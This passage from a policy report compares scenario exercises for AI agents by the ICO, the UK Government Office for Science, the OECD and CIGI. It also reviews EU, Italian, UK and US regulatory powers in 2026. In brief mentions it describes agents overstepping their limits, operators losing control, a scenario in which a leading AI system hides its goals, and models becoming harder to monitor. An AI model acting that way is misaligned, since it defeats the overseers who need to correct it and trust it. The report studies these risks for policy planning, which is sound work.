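| High adoption | Just good enough to be everywhere | Ubiquitous agents |
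| Low adoption | Scarce, simple agents | Agents in waiting |

In both low-capability scenarios, agents are little better than the chatbots of early 2026 and fail unpredictably. If few organisations use them, the harm is mostly limited to a small number of conspicuous failures. If adoption is high, companies put them into shopping apps, banking portals and public services because of marketing, competitive pressure or a belief that they are good enough. The agents misread requests, invent personal details and share the wrong information, and correcting them becomes a routine part of work.

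In the ICO's high-capability scenarios, agents handle more complex problems, with more autonomy and in more settings, and some can write and edit their own code. These agents still fall well short of superintelligence. The ICO doesn't assume that they will speed up AI research enough to cause an exponential rise in capability, and it expects agents to remain unsuitable for many uses.

In the "agents in waiting" scenario, the technology is ready before organisations are ready to adopt it. Developers have overcome many of the weaknesses of today's language models and built effective tools for controlling agents. But agents may be expensive, companies need time to reorganise around them, the law on liability may be unclear, and people remember earlier AI that didn't work. Organisations in highly regulated sectors decide that the legal and reputational risks outweigh the savings. Promising pilots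 go ahead, often with very sensitive data, but don't lead to wider use. Every system is custom-built, so the ICO expects each investigation to be complicated and different from the last. Some employees use agents without telling their employers.

In the "ubiquitous agents" scenario, people choose capable agents from marketplaces that resemble app stores. A person's shopping agent exchanges personal information with a retailer's sales agent as they negotiate. Someone with no training can ask an agent to write a system that processes other people's data.

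The ICO expects most of the harm in both high-capability scenarios to come from agents that work as intended. For example, a landlord might ask an agent to find out everything it can about a prospective tenant. A weak agent might confuse her with somebody else, while a capable one would correctly find her old addresses, her posts about an illness and her brother's criminal conviction. Improving the agent's accuracy doesn't help, because accuracy is what makes the search so intrusive. The regulator therefore has to restrict what agents may collect and for what purpose. When agents are everywhere, they still make some mistakes, but these are hard to spot among so much activity.

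### The case missing from the grid

The ICO counts reliability and alignment as parts of capability, along with autonomy, the complexity of an agent's goals and several other traits. It acknowledges that these may not improve together and that agents could, for example, become much faster but no more reliable. For the high-capability scenarios, however, it assumes some progress in managing and controlling agents, because organisations want technology they can rely on.

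Combining these traits is reasonable because two variables produce four scenarios, while making reliability a third would produce eight, which is a lot for a workshop to discuss. The ICO says the combined variable is sufficient for its purposes. But *Annex I* shows that reliability, controllability and security were separate candidates on the ICO's original list. Combining them also makes the two variables less independent, since companies are more likely to adopt agents they can rely on.

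The table separates what agents can do from how dependably they do it.

| | Unreliable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | The ICO's low-capability scenarios | No scenario |
| High ability | No scenario | The ICO's high-capability scenarios |

Reliable agents with limited ability, such as one that only moves appointments, are not much of a worry. Agents that are very able and widely used but unreliable could do more damage than any others in the grid. Suppose a company has a weak agent handle 1,000 refunds of £40 a week, and it wrongly pays one in ten, losing £4,000. The company then buys a better agent, which makes a fifth as many mistakes, and has it handle 1,000 weekly supplier payments of £4,000 each. The new agent sends 20 payments to the wrong place and loses £80,000 a week, 20 times as much as the weak agent lost.

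People would probably also supervise the better agent less closely. Users know they have to check agents that fail every day, but they have a good reason to stop checking one that nearly always succeeds.

This case may even be a normal stage of development. In Ord's half-life model, agents reach 99% success on tasks of a given length two to four years after they reach 50%, and METR's measurements suggest that the delay could be longer. Companies could therefore have agents that finish month-long jobs half the time long before they have agents that finish them dependably.

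Agents in 2026 partly fit this description. They top several hard benchmarks, but the Princeton team found only small gains in reliability. The Hugging Face attack and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both resulted from how models behaved, not from a lack of ability. But control has improved. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra overstepped far less often than its predecessor. The ICO was therefore right to assume some progress, but agents are not yet as dependable as those in its high-capability scenarios.

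AI agents are not yet adopted as widely as the high-capability scenarios assume. Software companies are closest to that level of adoption, and nuclear plants are far from it, so a regulator that covers many industries may have to deal with several scenarios at once.

### Five scenarios for British policymakers

*AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, is a planning guide for the whole British government. It sets out three paths for AI capability by 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

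The guide divides these paths into five scenarios and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The table shows three of these uncertainties. A high score for security means AI acts as intended, stays under human control and gives less help to malicious users.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (progress slows) | 1 | 4 | 1 | Organisations often limit agents' access, and people still have to step in at times |
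| Open Frontier (progress slows) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Agents often have significant autonomy, and operators occasionally lose control of them |
| Augmented Growth (progress continues) | 3 | 5 | 4 | People stay involved in most tasks, for example by reviewing results |
| Transformation Economy (progress continues) | 3 | 4 | 5 | Agents carry out whole projects, and people override them less and less |
| Take-Off (progress takes off) | 5 | 1 | 4 | People approve advice they barely understand, while the leading system hides its goals |

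The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable agents, but people have very different roles in them. In Augmented Growth, law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, while in Transformation Economy, economic pressure pushes them out. How much autonomy agents have is therefore partly a choice that regulators can influence. The Government Office for Science leaves UK government action out of the scenarios so that departments can test what their own policies would change.

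Scoring security separately allows for a very capable system that nobody controls, which the ICO's grid does not. But ordinary reliability is still part of capability. In both scenarios where progress continues, security scores at least 4 and errors are rare enough for people to trust AI, with errors exceptionally rare in Take-Off. The Government Office for Science merged an earlier scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which had the lowest score for safety, into Take-Off. None of the five current scenarios describes agents that can do a month's work but still make frequent mistakes.

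The Department of Health and Social Care based its own planning exercise on the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Errors are rare in all three, so unless the department added an unreliable version, it has not tested its plans against frequent errors, the problem a hospital is most likely to have with an agent in the next few years.

### Exercises outside the UK

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has similar scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI can do tasks that take people hours, but it needs detailed instructions and review. If it slows, AI can do some tasks that take days, and people still review important decisions. If it continues, AI completes many month-long professional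 tasks within limits that people set. If it accelerates, AI pursues broad strategic goals and revises them on its own.

The researchers assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of them. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. The evidence runs only to October 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level of capability than the paper describes.

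Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scenarios with the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. This threshold is stricter than the usual 50%, but an agent that meets it still fails one task in five. The paper also includes variants in which one ability lags behind the others, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". A regulator could add the missing case as a similar variant of the scenario in which progress continues, with unreliable agents.

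*AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a one-day national security exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025. It urges governments to start with the most challenging scenarios because these are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. That makes sense for disasters a country couldn't recover from, but it could draw attention away from frequent, smaller failures in hospitals and banks.

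### Whether unreliability will slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect sensitive uses to change slowly. In a 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, they argued that new methods are invented much faster than people adopt them, and that safety is a major reason for delay in high-stakes work. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that has had such an experience will want much better evidence before it buys another tool.

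The adoption figures mostly support them. In January the ICO had seen few agents in large-scale use. Even ordinary generative AI was uncommon in safety-critical work, where organisations preferred simpler models. The Government Office for Science estimates that about a quarter of UK firms use AI of any kind, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees use it.

The opposing view is that competition will force companies to deploy agents before the agents are ready. In its higher-adoption scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumes that an agent will cost much less than a person for the same job. Early adopters would then take business from slower rivals, and some firms would accept legal risks to get ahead. Suppose a lender can save £2 million a year by letting an agent decide loans without review, and sees a 10% chance each year of a £10 million penalty for bad decisions. The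 expected penalty is £1 million a year, so the lender goes ahead. If regulators raise the chance of a penalty to 30%, the expected penalty rises to £3 million and the lender doesn't go ahead. Neither calculation includes the harm to people wrongly refused a loan.

There is some evidence that companies are already giving agents more power in finance. AISI examined more than 1,000 public servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance servers increasingly let agents take consequential actions, such as transferring assets and trading, rather than only read and analyse data. However, this doesn't show how many people use these servers or how much money they risk.

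Both sides could be right about different organisations. Unreliability slows adoption when the organisation that chooses the agent also pays for its mistakes, as a hospital does when patients sue. Competition is more likely to drive adoption despite unreliability when customers or strangers bear the losses, or when the harm takes years to appear. Overall adoption figures don't show this difference. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that greater capability leads to greater adoption because reliability improves too, but it accepts that laws, culture and limited access could keep adoption low.

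### Legal powers in late 2026

The EU gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A team that size can investigate a few serious cases but can't repeat every developer's tests.

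Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use its full powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves.

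These powers apply to the companies that make the models. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are closer to what a bank or hospital needs, but the EU has delayed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, health insurance pricing and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

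The delay is long compared with the pace of development. Between August 2026 and December 2027, time horizons would grow sixteenfold if they doubled every four months, and about fivefold if they doubled every seven. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A lender therefore has an incentive to deploy its agent by November 2027. How far the exemption reaches will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

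From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it, update the assessment when relevant details change, and send the results to a regulator. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. A hospital or bank could start using the draft now.

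According to Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency can inspect companies without notice, and an agent may handle insurance claims only if the person who signs off has the authority and information to override it. An unannounced inspector could check this by watching that person work.

UK data protection law already applies to agents, and the ICO says organisations remain responsible for complying with it, whatever their agents do. The ICO is updating its guidance on automated decisions. It regulates the use of personal information, so it can act when an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong person, but other regulators handle cases such as an agent misreading a pressure gauge.

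Illinois has an audit law, but the national White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that six companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Audits would help hospitals and banks most if auditors examined how often agents fail in particular uses, as well as whether developers follow their own safety policies.

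### What regulators could do in each future

The table suggests a priority for each of the ICO's scenarios and for the case its grid leaves out.

| Future | Main source of harm | Priority for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | A few reckless deployments | Investigate individual complaints and publish the lessons |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | Frequent errors | Keep weak agents out of sensitive uses and make it easy for people to get mistakes corrected |
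| Agents in waiting | Intrusive or secret use by specialists | Supervise pilots closely and settle who is liable before wider use |
| Ubiquitous agents | Agents that work as intended | Limit what agents may collect, combine and pass to one another |
| Able, widespread and unreliable agents | Rare but serious errors and unauthorised actions | Require evidence for each sensitive use, limits that software enforces, and the power to suspend an agent quickly |

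Some measures would be useful in every row, which makes them a sensible place to start. Records that agents can't alter would help an investigator whether the agent made a mistake or did what its owner wanted. A duty to report serious incidents promptly would also help, since OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical.

Other measures could have large downsides if a regulator misjudges how reliable agents are. Requiring human approval for every action would prevent many errors by weak agents, but it would waste most of the value of reliable ones. Regulators could avoid this by writing rules that relax as an organisation provides better evidence that its agents are reliable.

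### Signs of which future is arriving

The Government Office for Science advises policymakers to decide what to measure to tell which future they are moving towards. The ICO plans to track how quickly organisations adopt agents and in which sectors. Several other measures would help to distinguish the scenarios.

| Measure | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Gap between 50% and 80% time horizons | If both horizons grow but the gap stays wide, agents are becoming more able without becoming dependable |
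| Agents' use in medicine, banking and infrastructure | If it stays low while test results improve, these sectors have "agents in waiting" |
| Share of payments, prescriptions and similar actions that agents take without approval | A rise shows that organisations are granting more autonomy, whether or not the agents deserve it |
| Causes of complaints | Wrong information suggests unreliable agents, and accurate but intrusive information suggests capable ones |
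| Serious failures per million actions | A falling rate is the most direct sign that agents are becoming safer |

Surveys should count agents separately from chatbots. The figure of one in four UK firms covers any use of AI, so it could double even if no agent gained the ability to make payments.

People may override agents less often because the agents have improved or because the people have stopped reading the agents' work. Regulators should therefore also ask for the results of tests that check whether reviewers catch planted errors.

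A count of incidents is ambiguous without a count of actions. If agents cause 10 serious incidents in 1 million actions one year and 50 in 10 million the next, incidents have risen fivefold but the rate has halved. The public suffers more harm, even though each action is safer. A regulator needs both figures and must be able to demand them from companies, which hold most of the data.
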